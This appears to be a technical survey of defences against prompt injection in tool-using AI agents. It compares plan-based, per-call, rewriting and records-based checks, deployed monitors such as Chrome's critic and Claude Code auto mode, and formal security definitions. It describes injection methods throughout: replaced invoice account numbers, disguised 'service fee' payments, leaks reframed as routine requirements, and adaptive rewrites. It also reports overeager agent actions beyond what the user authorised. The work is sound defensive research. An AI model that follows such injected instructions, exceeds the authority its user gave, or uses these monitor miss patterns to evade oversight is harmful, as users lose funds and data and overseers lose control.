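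On InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which a tool's result contains an attacker's instruction, ACE never ran the attacker's app. It ran the app that the task needed in 83.6% of cases with GPT-4o and 60.7% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although this measure doesn't show whether the output was correct. On three sets of tool-use tasks that do check the final result, ACE with GPT-4.1 got between 80% and 95% right. Queries took 12 to 21 seconds on average and cost between 1 and 27 cents. The cost was highest on the set with 26 installed apps, because ACE may have to compare every imaginary app with every installed one.

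On another benchmark, the attacker's app ran in 3 of 2,000 trials because it suited the user's request, not because of an injection. In one of these trials, the user asked about investing in a new sector, and the attacker's app offered market analysis. Planning from trusted input stops an app from adding itself to a plan, but it doesn't show whether a suitable app is trustworthy.

CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues built on top of CaMeL, can also check the order of events. CaMeL's own policies examine one call at a time, just before it runs, so they can't easily detect a step that the plan leaves out. CaMeLoT converts the planner's program into a finite-state machine, which is a map of every point the program could reach and every move between those points. It labels each point with the tools that have already run and the arguments that come from untrusted content. A standard program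 called a model checker then searches every path for a violation of the company's rules. One rule for payments is:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

"A" means "on every path" and "G" means "at every point", so the rule forbids any plan that could make a payment whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted content. A security team might also set rules about order, such as requiring human approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network, or requiring that the agent eventually resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens.

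When a plan breaks a rule, the model checker returns the path that breaks it, and the planner uses that path to write a new plan. No tool has run at this stage, so there are no actions, such as payments, to reverse.

In a simulated security team's workflow, CaMeLoT caught all seven deliberately unsafe plans and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues had chosen rules that CaMeL can't naturally express, so this shows what the new rules add but doesn't rank the two systems. They also ran both on AgentDojo, but without injections, so they didn't measure an attack success rate. CaMeLoT could reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies on tools with side effects. Most of the others depend on facts known only at run time, such as who can currently read a shared file.

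### Comparing each call with the request

ACE and CaMeLoT need a complete plan, so the agent can't change course after reading the email. Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, leave the ordinary agent loop in place and check each call as it comes:

1. An isolated model sees only the request and the tool descriptions. It lists the calls that the task should need, with their arguments.
2. The agent works as usual, reading untrusted content, and software intercepts each call before it runs.
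3. If the call exactly matches one on the list, it runs. If its tool isn't on the list at all, the software blocks it.
4. If the tool is on the list but the arguments differ, another model decides whether the difference is harmless. It sees the request, the list, the proposed call and the agent's stated reasoning.

The last step is necessary because models write the same thing in different ways, such as "last_week" and "lastweek". When Gong and Deng removed it and blocked every mismatch, PlanGuard raised false alarms in 27% of harmless cases in one half of InjecAgent and 38% in the other. With the step, the rates were 1.0% and 3.3%.

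Gong and Deng made the attacks more effective by telling the agent that it must execute any command in a tool's result. The attacks then succeeded 72.8% of the time against the undefended agent, which used DeepSeek-V3.2, and never against PlanGuard. But InjecAgent has 17 user tools and 62 attacker tools, so its attacks mostly add a call that the user's task doesn't need. PlanGuard blocks those calls without calling a model, so the result is much weaker evidence about attacks that change an argument. Gong and Deng also argue that PlanGuard would resist adaptive attacks, but they didn't test any. They also didn't measure the cost of the extra model calls or how many tasks the agent finished.

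PlanGuard's list also has no order and no count, so an exact repeat of an allowed payment would pass.

The 2026 revision of *SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues) uses a graph instead of a list. Before the task starts, a model uses the request and the tool descriptions to build a graph of the expected tool calls, the order in which they depend on each other, and where each argument should come from.

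| Type of source | Where the value should come from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | The user's request | "$50", when the user names the sum |
| Field | A particular field of an earlier result | The temperature from a weather tool |
| Output | Somewhere in an earlier result | An account number in the text of an email |

When the agent proposes a call, ordinary code looks for a step in the graph that uses the same tool, is ready to run and hasn't run yet. The call runs if exactly one step matches and every argument equals the value the code can look up. A repeated payment fails this test because the agent has already completed that step. A call with an argument of the "output" type also fails, because the code can't determine which words in the email are the right ones.

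Failing the test doesn't block the call. It sends the call to a second check, which calculates a score from four numbers between 0 and 1:

score = 0.7 × necessity + 0.1 × relevance + 0.1 × source + 0.1 × (1 − risk)

A model judges how necessary the action is for the user's task. Relevance measures how similar the agent's justification is to the request, and source rates where the action came from. Risk is a fixed number for each tool, such as 0.5 for sending an email and 1.0 for transferring money. Calls that score 0.8 or more run, those that score 0.5 or less are blocked, and the rest go to the user.

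With these weights, the score depends mostly on how necessary the model judges the action to be. If the model rates necessity at 0, the score can't exceed 0.3 and SIEVE blocks the call. If it rates necessity at 1, the score is at least 0.7, so SIEVE at most refers the call to the user, even for the riskiest transfer from the worst source. An attacker therefore mainly needs to make the action look necessary.

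On AgentDojo with DeepSeek-V3.1, SIEVE reduced the average attack success rate from 12.0% to 0.3%, while benign utility fell from 89.7% to 87.6%. AgentLure is harder because the agent has to infer what to do from the documents it reads. On that benchmark with DeepSeek V4 Pro, SIEVE reduced attack success from 33.1% to 5.9%, and benign utility fell from 100% to 97.5%.

SIEVE used about 17,800 tokens per AgentLure task, including about 4,800 for the defence itself. When Liang and colleagues sent every monitored action to the second check, the agent completed the same share of tasks but needed 3.6 checks per task instead of 2.05, so running the cheap test first saved money.

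When a model rewrote each injection using SIEVE's scoring rules and the record of the previous attempt, attack success rose from 5.9% to 7.5%. This is a mild test because the attacker got one rewrite per case, while the searches that broke earlier defences improved their injections over many rounds.

All 19 of the original attacks that succeeded did so because the user had asked the agent to carry out a task described in an email, event or other document, and the attacker had completely replaced that description. In one case, the user asked the agent to follow the action item in a calendar event called "Introductory Meeting". The attacker had changed the action item to sharing a budget file with an outsider, and SIEVE approved the action. The user's request authorised whatever the event contained, so comparing the action with the request couldn't reveal the attack.

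### Whether the call survives a rewritten email

An agent that forwards the inbox because an email told it to should stop if the same email loses its commanding tone. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, turn this idea into a test of what caused a call:

1. The agent reads the original content and proposes a call.
2. A model rewrites the content to weaken its instructions while keeping its facts. It turns structured data into ordinary sentences, then changes "You should send the report" to "The text states that the report should be sent."
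3. The software gives the agent the same request and the same history of actions, but with the rewritten content, and records what it proposes this time.
4. If the second run doesn't use the same tool, the software blocks the original call. If it makes an identical call, the original call runs. If only the arguments differ, another model decides whether the original call still fits the request.

Two runs of the same agent can take different actions for harmless reasons. If the software did not reuse the history of actions, it could flag an ordinary change of plan as an attack.

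A stricter setting also weakens claims that an action is necessary. For example, it would rewrite an email's claim that the agent must make a payment before it can finish as a claim only that the payment is relevant. In one test with GPT-4.1-mini, 12.2% of attacks succeeded at the weakest setting, which only turns structured data into sentences, and none succeeded at the two stronger settings.

AttriGuard uses the rewritten content only for checking and takes the actual arguments from the original. In the same test, showing the agent only the rewritten content also stopped every attack, but benign utility fell from 70.6% to 61.8%, probably because rewriting damages details that the agent needs.

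He et al. tested AttriGuard on AgentDojo with four fixed attacks, none of which succeeded on any of four models. Compared with no defence, benign utility (the share of tasks completed when there is no attack) rose from 57.6% to 67.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell from 59.8% to 54.4% with Llama 3.3 70B. CaMeL also stopped every attack in these tests, but completed only 38.0% and 37.0% of the tasks, respectively. Tasks took about three times as long with AttriGuard as without a defence. With Gemini, each took about 32 seconds under AttriGuard and 165 seconds under CaMeL.

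The adaptive tests are more informative. An automated attack that used knowledge of how AttriGuard works was allowed 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. It succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama. Under the same conditions, it succeeded against PromptArmor in 29.5% of cases with Gemini and 41.0% with Llama. Raising the limit to 500 attempts with Gemini produced no further successes against AttriGuard.

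Every successful attack aimed to make the agent visit a certain website. The attacker didn't need to give an instruction, because a remark that more information was available there was enough. An agent looking for information might reasonably follow such a remark, so the agent still made the call after the rewriting. AttriGuard's resistance therefore depends on how much the attacker's goal differs from the user's.

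He and colleagues also excluded tasks in which the user lets untrusted content fully determine an action or a critical argument, and attacks that change only the agent's written output. Together, these exclusions removed 4 of the 96 user tasks they counted in AgentDojo and 62 of the 944 attack cases. When AttriGuard allows a call that the user left to untrusted content, they don't regard this as an error in identifying the cause, because the user authorised the content to decide. This applies even to a request to pay the account given in an email.

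### Comparing a call with the company's records

Accounting departments already have a way to catch a false account number, which is to compare it with the number on file. Ordinary code can do the same if the payment tool has separate typed fields for the supplier, account, amount and invoice number:

```python
def check_payment(call, records):
    supplier = records.find_supplier(call.supplier_id)
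    if supplier is None:
        return "ask a person"
    if call.account != supplier.account:
        return "refuse"
    if records.already_paid(call.invoice_number):
        return "refuse"
    if call.amount > records.amount_owed(supplier):
        return "refuse"
    return "allow"
```

A provenance policy refuses any account number from an email, whereas this check allows one that matches the record. The code reads no text from the supplier, so an attacker can't use that text to influence it. The same limits apply whether the agent proposed the payment because of an attack or because it misread a genuine invoice.

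The agent must not be able to change the records, though. If it can update supplier details, an attacker can send one email announcing new bank details and another with an invoice, and the payment would then match the altered record. Changes to supplier records therefore need a stronger check than payments do, such as a call to a known phone number.

Fixed rules work less well when the same value is right for one task and wrong for another. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of Progent, which restricts tool calls through rules written in a special-purpose language. In some tasks, the user wants to email a colleague called Lily White. In others, the user wants to delete a calendar event, and an injection tells the agent to email her instead. A list of approved recipients must either include her and allow the attack, or leave her out and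 block the genuine emails. Progent blocked 97.7% of attacks in this test but allowed only 69.2% of harmless runs.

Agent-Sentry learns its limits from records of an agent's earlier legitimate runs. A small classifier looks at the order of the tool calls and the source of each argument, then labels the new call safe, unsafe or uncertain. If the label is uncertain, the software checks whether sensitive values, such as recipients and account numbers, have appeared in legitimate runs and come from a trusted source. If the call is still uncertain, a model compares it with the user's request and short excerpts from the untrusted content.

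Sequeira and colleagues generated several thousand runs to train and test this system. On runs held back from training, it allowed 96.4% of the harmless ones and blocked 96.8% of the attacks. Only 3.1% of decisions went to the model. The other checks took under 10 milliseconds per run, while each call to the model took 1.2 seconds.

The same system did worse on recorded runs from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, where it allowed 64.4% of the harmless runs and blocked 90.9% of the attacks. A version with handwritten patterns in place of the classifier allowed 95.1% of the harmless runs and blocked 94.3% of the attacks when fitted and tested on the same runs. On held-back runs, it allowed 87.1% and blocked 93.2%, which is a better guide to how it would perform in use. All of these figures come from replaying recorded runs, so they measure how often the system would have interrupted a run, not how many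 tasks an agent would have finished.

The account number on a supplier's first invoice isn't in the company's records or the earlier runs, so Agent-Sentry's model looks at how the number appears in the document. It can catch an added line such as "use this account instead", because invoices don't normally contain commands. But Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that it won't reliably catch a fake invoice that looks just like a real one.

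### The invoice under each check

In the invoice example, the attacker might add an instruction to forward the inbox, or might replace the account number. Liang and colleagues describe a third attack, in which a document contains the genuine account but also tells the agent to pay a "service fee" to a different one. This payment is an extra action, but it uses a tool that the task already needs. The table shows how each design's rules apply to the three attacks.

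| Check | Forwarding the inbox | Extra "service fee" | Changed account number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Impossible under the plan | Impossible under the plan | Allowed |
| CaMeLoT | Impossible under the plan | Impossible under the plan | Plan refused, even if the number is genuine |
| PlanGuard | Blocked | A model decides | A model decides |
| SIEVE | A model decides | A model decides | A model decides, or allowed if the number has its own field |
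| AttriGuard | Blocked if rewriting removes the instruction's effect | Blocked if rewriting removes the instruction's effect | Allowed |
| Company records | Allowed, unless a separate rule covers email | Blocked if the account isn't on file | Blocked if the supplier is on file |

Most of the designs handle the forwarding attack well, because nothing in the user's request calls for forwarding. The changed account number is much harder to catch. ACE's analysis checks who may receive information, and the payment app has to receive some account number, so a false one can pass the check. AttriGuard's rewriting preserves facts, so the rewritten email contains the same false number and the second run sends the payment there too.

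Gong and Deng admit that for a request such as "Pay the bill in the email", PlanGuard can verify that paying is appropriate but has nothing to compare the account number with. Its model would have to accept most unfamiliar account numbers, or the assistant could rarely pay an invoice. SIEVE's model has a similar problem. If the email tool returned the account number in a separate field, SIEVE wouldn't consult the model. Its code would confirm that the agent had copied the number correctly from the expected field and let the false payment through on the fast path.

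CaMeLoT and a check against the company's records do catch the changed number, but in different ways. CaMeLoT rejects the plan before anyone has read the email, because the plan would take the account number from it. The planner could then propose taking the number from the company's record, if the company has marked that record as trusted. The new plan would still break the payment rule above, because the amount also comes from the email. The company would have to relax the rule for amounts and rely on a spending limit instead.

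For suppliers already on file, a fixed plan and a comparison with the company's records would together stop all three attacks, without relying on a model to detect that something was wrong.

### When a check refuses legitimate work

Suppose the supplier's email gives the amount in euros, but the payment tool accepts only dollars. The agent needs a currency converter, which the user's request didn't mention. PlanGuard would probably leave the converter off its list and block the call without consulting a model. This would be a false refusal, where a verifier blocks an action the user would have wanted. False refusals are most likely when a necessary step becomes apparent only after the agent has read something.

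The other designs would respond differently. SIEVE would send the call to its model, which could identify the conversion as necessary. AttriGuard would probably allow it, because the rewritten email would still give the amount in euros. Under ACE, if the plan didn't already include the conversion, the agent couldn't propose it, and the task would fail without any call being refused.

The performance of IPIGuard, a defence that draws up a graph of tool calls in advance, seems to depend heavily on the task. When He and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it completed 73.9% of tasks, compared with 57.6% for the undefended agent. The graph seemed to help by keeping the agent from asking unnecessary questions. On AgentLure, where the agent has to work out its actions from what it reads, IPIGuard completed only 42.5% of tasks, while the undefended agent completed all of them.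 The two tests used different models, but such a large reversal suggests that AgentDojo understates how much planning tool calls in advance reduces task completion when the necessary actions are hard to foresee.

IPIGuard also let through fewer of AgentLure's 320 attacks than SIEVE did (9 versus 19). But SIEVE completed more than twice as many harmless tasks because it could approve steps that weren't in its graph. All 19 attacks that got past SIEVE exploited this flexibility, so a company can't avoid the risk and keep all of the benefit just by adjusting the threshold.

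Long tasks give a verifier more chances to make a mistake. With Llama 3.3 70B, AttriGuard's benign utility fell by about 20% on AgentDojo's travel tasks, which can require up to 18 tool calls. If a check wrongly refused 1% of legitimate calls, with each error independent of the others, an 18-call task would have a 17% chance of at least one false refusal.

CaMeLoT produces false refusals for different reasons. Before a plan runs, it can't determine whether the user or a stranger wrote a calendar entry, so it treats the entry as untrusted. It also ignores the conditions on branches and loops, so it may refuse a plan because of a path that could never occur. In the AgentDojo comparison without attacks, CaMeLoT and CaMeL both blocked the plans for 17 of the 97 tasks, including 6 of the 16 banking tasks. Some of those plans really would have used a value from an untrusted source in a sensitive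 action, as many ordinary banking requests do.

The timing of a refusal affects how much harm it does. If CaMeLoT refuses a plan, the agent has lost only the time it spent planning. A refusal halfway through a task may leave the work partly done, for example with an invoice paid but not recorded. AttriGuard returns an empty result with a warning and lets the agent continue, while SIEVE adds a hint that directs the agent back to the original task. Either response may help the agent find another way to do the task, unless the refused call was the only way.

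A verifier can also ask the user, as SIEVE does for middling scores. In its tests, a model played the user and saw only the original request, so it couldn't confirm details that appeared only in a document. A real user could easily settle the question about the currency converter by opening the supplier's email.

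## What makes a check independent

A second model is a cheaper reviewer than the user, but it may repeat the agent's mistake, especially if it reads the same email. A check can be independent of the agent in three senses:

- It reads different input. An instruction in the supplier's email can't directly influence a check that never receives the email.
- It is a different model, or ordinary code. Wording that misleads one model may not mislead another, and code that compares two account numbers doesn't respond to wording at all.
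- The agent can't override it. Software runs the check before the action and enforces a refusal, whatever the agent writes.

A design can have one kind of independence without the others. AttriGuard tests the agent's own model on a rewritten email, so the input differs but the model doesn't. The second-opinion check for fake cookie notices used another company's model but gave it the same screenshot.

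### Two checks that each miss 10% of attacks

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of attacks, and either one can block an action. An attack gets through only if both miss it:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are unrelated, the second check misses 10% of the attacks that got past the first, so 1% get through both (0.1 × 0.1). If the second misses half of what the first missed, 5% get through. If both miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get through, and the second check adds nothing. The separate miss rates don't determine the combined rate, so a developer has to run both checks on the same attacks and count the attacks that both miss.

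Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes enough numbers to do this for one pair. In auto mode, a model approves or blocks the coding agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers each work through a series of ordinary permission prompts, plus one containing a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 937.

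Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the human testers caught only 6 of them. The other 110 got past both. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to auto mode's, about 100 would have got through. Adding the testers would have reduced the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%, mainly because they caught so few commands overall. But they also caught a smaller share of the commands that auto mode missed (5%) than of those it blocked (15%), perhaps because some commands look harmless to both models and people.

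Two language models may share even more errors. *Pramana* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which pairs agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong, and more often when they came from the same family. This suggests that the models' errors are related, but the 60% can't go straight into the formula, which needs the chance that the second model is wrong at all. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence about attacks. Injections against models acting as judges transferred between open models 50.5% to 62.6% of the time, and in preliminary experiments, committees of models from a single family gained much less from voting.

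Ordinary code fails differently from a model, but it can also fail more often. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites a test in which a layer of fixed rules had a miss rate of 52.9%, while three model judges had accuracies between 83.6% and 85.2%. The judges' similar accuracies don't show whether they failed on the same cases.

All these figures come from fixed sets of cases. An attacker who can try many attacks will look for one that gets past both checks, so even a joint miss rate measured at 1% may be higher against such an attacker.

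### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

The agent in Google's Chrome browser has a planner that reads web pages, so a malicious page might take it over. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that reviews each action the planner proposes. The critic receives metadata about the action but no raw page content, and it vetoes any action it judges not to serve the user's goal. After a veto, the planner gets feedback and tries a new plan, and it can return control to the user after repeated failures. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes the same arrangement eight months later.

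Google credits the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations for Chrome's critic. Unlike CaMeL's planner, Chrome's reads untrusted content, so the critic has to catch bad actions that could not have entered CaMeL's plan. The critic reads different input from the planner and can veto its actions, but Google built both with Gemini. A false statement that misleads the planner might also mislead the critic if it reached that model too, so the protection depends mostly on what the critic's metadata can contain.

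Parker writes that the critic "cannot be poisoned directly from the web". An indirect route remains, because the planner reads the page before it proposes an action, so the page can influence the proposal. Parker also rules out only "unfiltered" web content and doesn't list the metadata fields, so the table shows some that a reviewer of browser actions might need.

| Possible field | How a page could influence it | What the critic can't judge without the page |
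|---|---|---|
| Web address | The site's owner chose it | Whether the site is what its name suggests |
| Button label | The page's author wrote it | What the button does |
| Text to enter | The planner may have copied it from the page | Whether the text is correct |
| Planner's reason | The planner wrote it after reading the page | Whether the reason is true |

The risk depends on the field's type, as it does for a handoff. If the critic receives the planner's reason as free text, the critic's safety depends partly on how well a model resists persuasion.

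In the invoice example, the critic should easily veto forwarding the inbox, but like PlanGuard, it would have nothing to check a false account number against. It might also veto legitimate work, such as registering on the supplier's website when the site requires that before payment, because it can't read the page that gives the reason for registering.

Chrome has other controls for some of these cases. Ordinary code checks a list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and asks the user before the agent visits one. The agent also tries to pause before a purchase or payment, which would give the user a chance to check the account number. Other code limits model-written web addresses to known public ones, so that the model can't hide private data in them.

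Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use. A gating function determines which sites are relevant to the task and, like the critic, isn't exposed to untrusted content. The full design separates sites the agent may only read from sites where it may also click and type, but the first version tracked only the second group.

Google runs automated attacks against the whole system and offers up to $20,000 to researchers who breach it. Neither Parker nor Berschadski says how often the critic misses attacks or refuses wrongly.

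### What other deployed checks read

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have made different choices about what their checks read.

| Check | Reads tool results | Reads the agent's explanations | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | No | No | Blocks the action |
| OpenAI Codex Auto-review | Yes | Yes, but not hidden reasoning | Blocks the action, but reviews only requests to leave the sandbox |
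| Microsoft Copilot Studio's external check | Yes | Yes | Blocks the action, but by default allows it if no answer arrives within a second |
| Microsoft Task Adherence | Yes | Yes | Returns a warning that the developer's software must act on |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains why its classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Injections arrive in tool results, and the agent's own explanations could lead the classifier to make a bad decision. If a file tells the agent to post passwords to an outside address, the classifier can reject the post without seeing the file.

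In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user authorised with no attacker involved. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly requested. The chosen version can't tell where a value came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish an identifier the agent looked up from one it invented. It also can't tell that an account number came from an email.

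Auto-review can answer that question because it reads the tool results, but this also exposes it to any injection in them. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the reviewer as another Codex agent with a narrower job. The reviewer runs only when the main agent asks to cross the boundary of its sandbox, the restricted environment in which it normally works, so it does not review harmful actions that the sandbox permits.

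Users can weaken that boundary themselves. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. Anthropic found similar rules among its users, and auto mode ignores them.

Microsoft (2026) gives an example much like the invoice case. An agent processes every message sent to a company's invoice address, and one message contains hidden instructions to search internal documents and email the results to the attacker. Microsoft Defender, a security product, receives the proposed search before it runs and blocks it. Defender can also inspect other companies' agents through hooks, points where an agent's software pauses to call outside code. A check from another vendor is less likely to share the agent's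 model, though Defender still reads the untrusted tool results.

The one-second limit in the table comes from Microsoft's documentation for external checks in Copilot Studio. Administrators can choose to block the request when the check does not respond, and that setting makes more sense for an agent that can make payments. Microsoft's Task Adherence, a preview feature, leaves all enforcement to the developer.

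### Published error rates

Microsoft describes these checks without giving error rates. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some, but their test sets differ too much to rank the results.

| Check | Test set | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
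| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |

Both checks rarely interrupt legitimate work. Auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, and Auto-review refused 0.9% of the boundary-crossing actions that OpenAI's users had approved. The 0.7% miss rate covers attempts to run an attacker's code, leak secrets or upload data. The rate rose to 9.8% when Trębacz and colleagues also counted destructive deletions and data tampering, although they considered most of the additional misses too minor to block.

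A second check can also reduce security, as auto mode's figures show. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower stage with the same input reviews only those, so the system blocks an action only if both stages flag it. The second stage reduced the false refusal rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% for overeager actions and from 1.8% to 5.7% for data leaks. The earlier calculation applies only when either check alone can block an action.

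In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, doesn't authorise every deletion that might help. Hiding tool results from the classifier can't correct this error, because the ambiguity is in the user's own words.

Outside testers have since tried to break both products. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more context. Software can look up some of that context, such as whether a code repository is public, so the classifier gets more information without reading an attacker's text.

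Anthropic also commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran with no permission checks, so nearly all the resistance came from the models, and the test provides little evidence about the classifier. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, which suggests the reviewer stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The attackers had tuned their injections against an older Claude model, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

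Later that month, however, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he says works 80% of the time. Trębacz and colleagues likewise report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they don't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees.

### Rewording the same leak

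A check that judges wording can fail when an attacker rewrites a request without changing its effect. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, measured this with an agent that had to summarise a web page. The agent also held a fake secret that it was allowed to send to only one trusted site. Each malicious page was designed to make the agent send the secret elsewhere, and the tools recorded the agent's attempts without carrying them out.

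Ten types of openly worded attack never succeeded against gpt-4o. Rahman and Kim then presented the same leak as a routine technical requirement, or made the destination look trustworthy. The two strongest versions succeeded in every trial. Across all eight pages in this set, including one that kept the original wording, the success rate was 40%.

Small changes in wording had a large effect. Five paraphrases of one strong page had success rates from 0% to 100%, averaging 52%. An attacker who tried three of them at random would have about a 96% chance of at least one working. Inventing a new approach was much harder, and 13 pages written from scratch failed in all 130 trials.

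The agent apparently didn't recognise these requests as leaks. Removing the instruction to protect the secret raised the attack success rate only from 31.9% to 38.1%, which is within the variation between runs. Yet when Rahman and Kim asked the smaller gpt-4o-mini only whether a page contained an instruction to disclose a secret, it flagged all 80 malicious pages and no clean ones. The same model had leaked the secret in 62.5% of trials as the agent. A separate reviewer can therefore help even if it reads the same page and uses the same model. But this reviewer's prompt described the behaviour to look for, and the attacks weren't designed to deceive it.

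Rahman and Kim compared several defences on a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, using the reworded attacks.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Separate input channel for web content | 38.8% |
| SecAlign, trained to resist injections | 32.5% |
| List of permitted destinations | 0% |
| Planner that never sees the page, with a reader that never sees the secret | 0% |

The differences among the first three rows may be chance, since identical runs of the gpt-4o experiment differed by up to about 13 percentage points. The result for permitted destinations is zero because the rule blocks any transmission to an unlisted site, regardless of its content. The split between planner and reader works similarly, because the model exposed to the attack has no secret to reveal. The split also kept 90% of the agent's utility, though summarising one page is an easy task for such a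 design.

A check on the outgoing content was less reliable. Rahman and Kim wrote a guard that searched outgoing data for the secret, but it often failed when the agent sent the secret in an altered form. A version that could reverse the expected alterations stopped every attempt that used them, but a third of attempts with new alterations succeeded.

ChatGPT checks outgoing data with a feature called Safe Url. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), it detects when the assistant would send information from the conversation to a third party, then blocks the transmission or asks the user. OpenAI's stated aim is only to prevent an agent from quietly leaking user data through a web address, and it doesn't promise that a page's content is trustworthy.

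None of Rahman and Kim's 48 valid attempts against ChatGPT itself succeeded, but they couldn't determine which safeguard was responsible. Their other results come from older models that took a single step, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents. The advantage of restricting destinations doesn't depend on the model, but it requires a list of acceptable destinations. A company has such a list for its existing suppliers, but a general web assistant may not. The list also can't prevent harm at a permitted destination, such as paying a genuine supplier twice.

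### VeriGrey's attacks on common defences

*VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested defences with a tool that repeatedly rewrites an injection. A language model makes the attacker's task look like a necessary part of the user's task, and the tool records which calls the agent makes in response. The tool keeps any version that produces a new sequence of calls, even if the attack fails, and rewrites it further.

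The table gives results for GPT-4.1 on 31 AgentDojo tasks. The tool could run the agent up to 100 times per user task, and an attacker's goal counted as achieved if the attack succeeded at least once. So these rates are higher than the chance that a single injection works.

| Defence | Benign utility | Goals achieved, simpler search | Goals achieved, VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 41.2% | 69.7% |
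| Repeating the user's request | 86.5% | 17.4% | 65.2% |
| Marking untrusted text | 81.0% | 36.4% | 67.6% |
| Injection detector | 50.4% | 5.2% | 21.6% |
| Tool filter | 81.7% | 12.8% | 17.4% |

Repeating the user's request looked effective against the simpler search but hardly affected VeriGrey. The detector stopped many more attacks but reduced benign utility by about 35 percentage points. The tool filter let through the fewest VeriGrey attacks and reduced benign utility only slightly. It relies on the agent's own model, but only before that model has read any untrusted content.

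The filter was less effective for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. VeriGrey achieved nine of ten attacker goals without the filter and five with it. Coding agents often need a command line, and that one tool can read, change or send almost anything, so removing the other tools gives less protection.

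## What can be proved, for one agent and for several

A search like VeriGrey's can show that a defence fails, but if it finds nothing, a better attacker may still succeed. A proof can cover every attack of a certain kind, including ones nobody has thought of. But a proof needs an exact definition of security, and the most obvious one excludes many useful agents.

### Why a calendar assistant fails noninterference

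Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference in 1982. A system has this property if what an outsider observes never depends on data the outsider isn't allowed to see. For an agent, the outsider is an attacker who can send it emails and receive its messages, and the protected data is the user's private information. The agent has noninterference if, whatever the attacker sends, changing that information would never change the agent's messages to the attacker.

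Suppose Alice tells her assistant to answer meeting requests with the times she is free. The replies depend on her calendar, so the assistant fails noninterference even if it never obeys an injection. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) discusses the usual remedy, declassification, which adds a policy listing what the system may release. Someone has to write that policy for each task, and it doesn't describe what an injection adds.

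An agent can obey an injected instruction and still be secure. For example, if an attacker's email tells the assistant to send Alice's free times, the attacker learns only what an ordinary meeting request would have revealed.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Dongol's framework, PlanTERS, covers agents with a trusted planner that fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, as CaMeL's does. A language model then performs steps such as summarising an email. Unlike a quarantined model, it can also call tools, so instructions in an email may lead it to add a call. A verifier allows or refuses each tool call and each read of untrusted content.

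PlanTERS compares this agent with an imaginary reference agent with the same plan and verifier but a model that never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is relatively secure if it leaks only what the reference agent would also leak.

In simplified notation, let A(s, x) be what the attacker observes from the real agent when the user's data is s and the attacker sends x. Let R(s, x) be the same for the reference agent. The two definitions are then:

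- Noninterference: A(s₁, x) = A(s₂, x) for all s₁, s₂ and x.
- Relative security: if A(s₁, x) ≠ A(s₂, x) for some x, then R(s₁, y) ≠ R(s₂, y) for some y.

The calendar assistant passes because the messages x and y can differ. An injected "send your calendar" makes the assistant reveal the calendar, but a genuine meeting request would make the reference agent reveal it too. If the assistant also holds a password reset code, it fails, because an injection could make it include the code in its reply and no email would make the reference agent do that.

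Letting y differ also makes the definition too permissive in some cases. Suppose an agent's task is to tell anyone who guesses a PIN whether the guess is right. For any two different PINs, there is a guess to which the reference agent would give different answers. An agent that an injection causes to send the whole PIN therefore still counts as relatively secure, even though a genuine guess reveals only whether that guess is right. Dongol also defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, in which y can depend on x but not on the user's data. The PIN agent does not satisfy it.

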